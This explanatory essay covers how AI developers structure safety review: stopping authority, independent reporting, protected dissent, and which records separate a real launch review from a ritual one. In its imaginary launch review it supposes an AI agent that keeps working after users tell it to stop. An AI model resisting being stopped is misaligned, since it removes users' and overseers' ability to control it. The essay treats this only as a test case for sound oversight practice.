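Supporters of formal process often recommend six features: stop-work authority that somebody has used, a reporting line independent of the product schedule, experts close to the work, protection for dissent, published reasons for decisions, and a routine for removing useless rules. The evidence for these features is uneven and comes mostly from case histories.

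**Stopping authority** affects risk most directly, because a review that can't change a decision can't prevent harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, July 2026), a paper on what AI developers have failed to learn from disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger, argues that an organization must not only permit staff to raise concerns but also agree in advance that certain concerns will settle the matter, so that staff don't have to win the argument each time.

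Large internet companies use error budgets to keep services running. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, engineers stop launching new features until it is reliable again. Executives can often overrule them, but the company deliberately makes this unpleasant by requiring a written review afterward. The method suits outages because they are frequent, easy to measure and expensive for the company. Catastrophes are neither frequent nor easy to measure, so an AI developer would have to base its budget on failed tests. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that test results can stop a launch.

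The evidence for **independent reporting** includes the contrast between NASA's safety staff, who depended on the Shuttle program for funding, and the US Navy's submarine program. The closest thing to a measurement of its effect comes from government inspectors, who are as independent as a reviewer can be. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* combined 12 publications and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. Results varied enormously, and the two most recent publications put the reduction at 11%. AI developers seem to have done little to set up independent internal checks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for having an internal audit function involved in AI governance.

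The case for **expertise close to the work** is mostly common sense, since a reviewer who doesn't understand a test can't tell whether it was a good one. The nuclear plants whose staff thought more highly of their training had fewer unplanned shutdowns that year (a correlation of −0.46), but the correlation nearly disappeared a year later (−0.09).

**Protected dissent** has better support. Morrow and colleagues found that sites where staff saw less of a questioning attitude around them had more safety complaints to the regulator, both in the same year (−0.41) and the next (−0.48). The researchers explain that employees go to the regulator when they lose confidence that anyone inside will act. A company can't get the same benefit by assigning someone to disagree. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was insincere or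 the rest of the team saw it as a formality. A critic also needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

Published reasons let outsiders compare what a company said before a launch with what happened afterward, but they may not make the launch safer. Kroll and colleagues point out that many standards now exist for documenting AI systems, but hardly anyone has studied whether the documents improve safety.

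The evidence for **removing useless rules** is the thinnest, and the best of it comes from the small Australian trial of pre-task safety cards. A company that has never dropped a procedure has probably never checked whether its procedures work. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove the company is unsafe.

### Can a company install a safety culture?

Kroll and colleagues warn managers against treating those six features as a list of things to acquire. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's observation that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system they can install. In their view, culture is a set of shared habits and meanings that grows out of an organization's history and the distribution of power within it. It affects which actions people think they can take, but people still have to take them. For example, a junior pilot may feel free to overrule a captain,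 but the habit will last only if the airline accepts an occasional unnecessary diversion.

In their account, Silicon Valley Bank had every component an inspector might have looked for, including a risk department, a risk model and a stress test. The test correctly showed that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank, but the risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, interest rates had risen and the bank collapsed.

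The warning has limits. Kroll and colleagues drew their lessons from disasters, so they can't show how many organizations rushed their work and rewarded growth without having an accident. They also want AI safety to concentrate on harms that are already occurring, and they reject the focus on hypothetical future systems, which are the subject of much of a frontier safety framework. Managers also need somewhere to start. The US Navy taught a safety culture in its submarine program, rather than installing one, through decades of training and enforced rules. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019), who assess safety culture at nuclear sites, recommend starting with how managers behave and make decisions, which is more practical than waiting for a culture to grow but harder than buying a training course.

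### One safety department or safety in every team?

A separate safety department can say no to a product team without defying its own boss. It also gives specialists a career, applies one standard to every product, and can notice a danger that spans several teams. But it often hears about a design only after it has become expensive to change, and everyone else may decide that safety is the department's job.

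Safety staff who work inside product teams hear about problems early, when they may be quick to fix. But these staff also share their team's deadline, work closely with the people they might have to stop, and may depend on the head of the product for their next promotion. Standards can also come to differ between teams, and there may be nobody adding up the risks across the company.

OpenAI and Google have recently moved safety staff in opposite directions, but there is little direct evidence about which arrangement prevents more harm. Arguments about this tend to combine advising a team with judging its work. It probably helps to separate the two, because an adviser needs the team's trust and a judge must be free to reach conclusions that could damage it.

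Some organizations therefore use both. Microsoft gave each product team a security adviser and also required a Final Security Review by its central security team. Kroll and colleagues write that highly reliable organizations similarly spread safety duties widely but make clear who is accountable for each decision. They add that overlapping duties create coordination problems.

Safety review that is both close to the work and independent of the product team is expensive. A company of 40 people could put one safety engineer in the product team and pay an outsider to judge the finished work. At a larger company, reviewers are probably too far from the work if they keep discovering serious problems in the last week before a launch, and they may be too close to a product team if they have not disagreed with it all year.

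### An imaginary launch review

Suppose a developer plans to release an AI agent on March 22. In January it wrote a rule against releasing the agent if, in more than one of every 1,000 trials, the agent keeps working after a user tells it to stop. On March 15, testers report seven failures in 2,000 trials, or 3.5 per 1,000.

In a working review, the testers send this result to a reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. She blocks the launch, the company cancels its announcement, and engineers retrain the agent. The testers then repeat the test on the exact version that customers will get. They need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The agent goes on sale three weeks late, and the company publishes both the failed test and the successful one.

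In a ritual review, the same people hold the same meeting. Somebody suggests that the agent has improved since the test, so the company runs a quick check of 300 trials, finds no failures, and goes ahead with the launch on March 22. An agent that still failed 3.5 times per 1,000 trials would pass such a check about 35% of the time.

Both reviews produce a list of attendees, a passing test result and a signed approval. An auditor would need other records to tell them apart, and the company could try to game each one:

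| Sign | Record to ask for | How the company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopping authority** | Messages from the week of March 15 that link the new date to the failed test | Announce an unrealistic date, then describe the inevitable delay as a safety decision |
| **Independent reporting** | Who sets the reviewer's pay and who can replace her | Let her report to the board on paper while the head of product decides her bonus |
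| **Expertise close to the work** | Logs of when testers got the agent and which version they tested | List eminent experts who had it for two days |
| **Protected dissent** | The objection, the written reply, and what job the objector has a year later | Appoint an official critic whom nobody has to answer |
| **Published reasons** | The January rule and the result of March 15 | Publish 200 pages that mention only the second test |
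| **Removing useless rules** | A list of abandoned steps, with evidence that each achieved nothing | Abandon the tests that delay launches, or merge ten forms into one and report nine removals |

Records that people made before they knew the result are the hardest to fake. The January rule is valuable for that reason, as are calendars, version histories and messages that nobody wrote for an auditor. It also helps if the auditor picks which launches to examine, because a company with 20 products can delay an unimportant one with little loss and cite that delay for years. It would lose too much by delaying its main product for show when a competitor is about to launch.

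An honest company may look worse to an auditor than a dishonest one, because a working safety review leaves a record of failed tests, arguments and missed deadlines. If auditors mark companies down for recorded failures, testers will learn to run shorter tests or report problems by word of mouth. Auditors should ask more questions when a company has a year of launches without one failed test or written objection.
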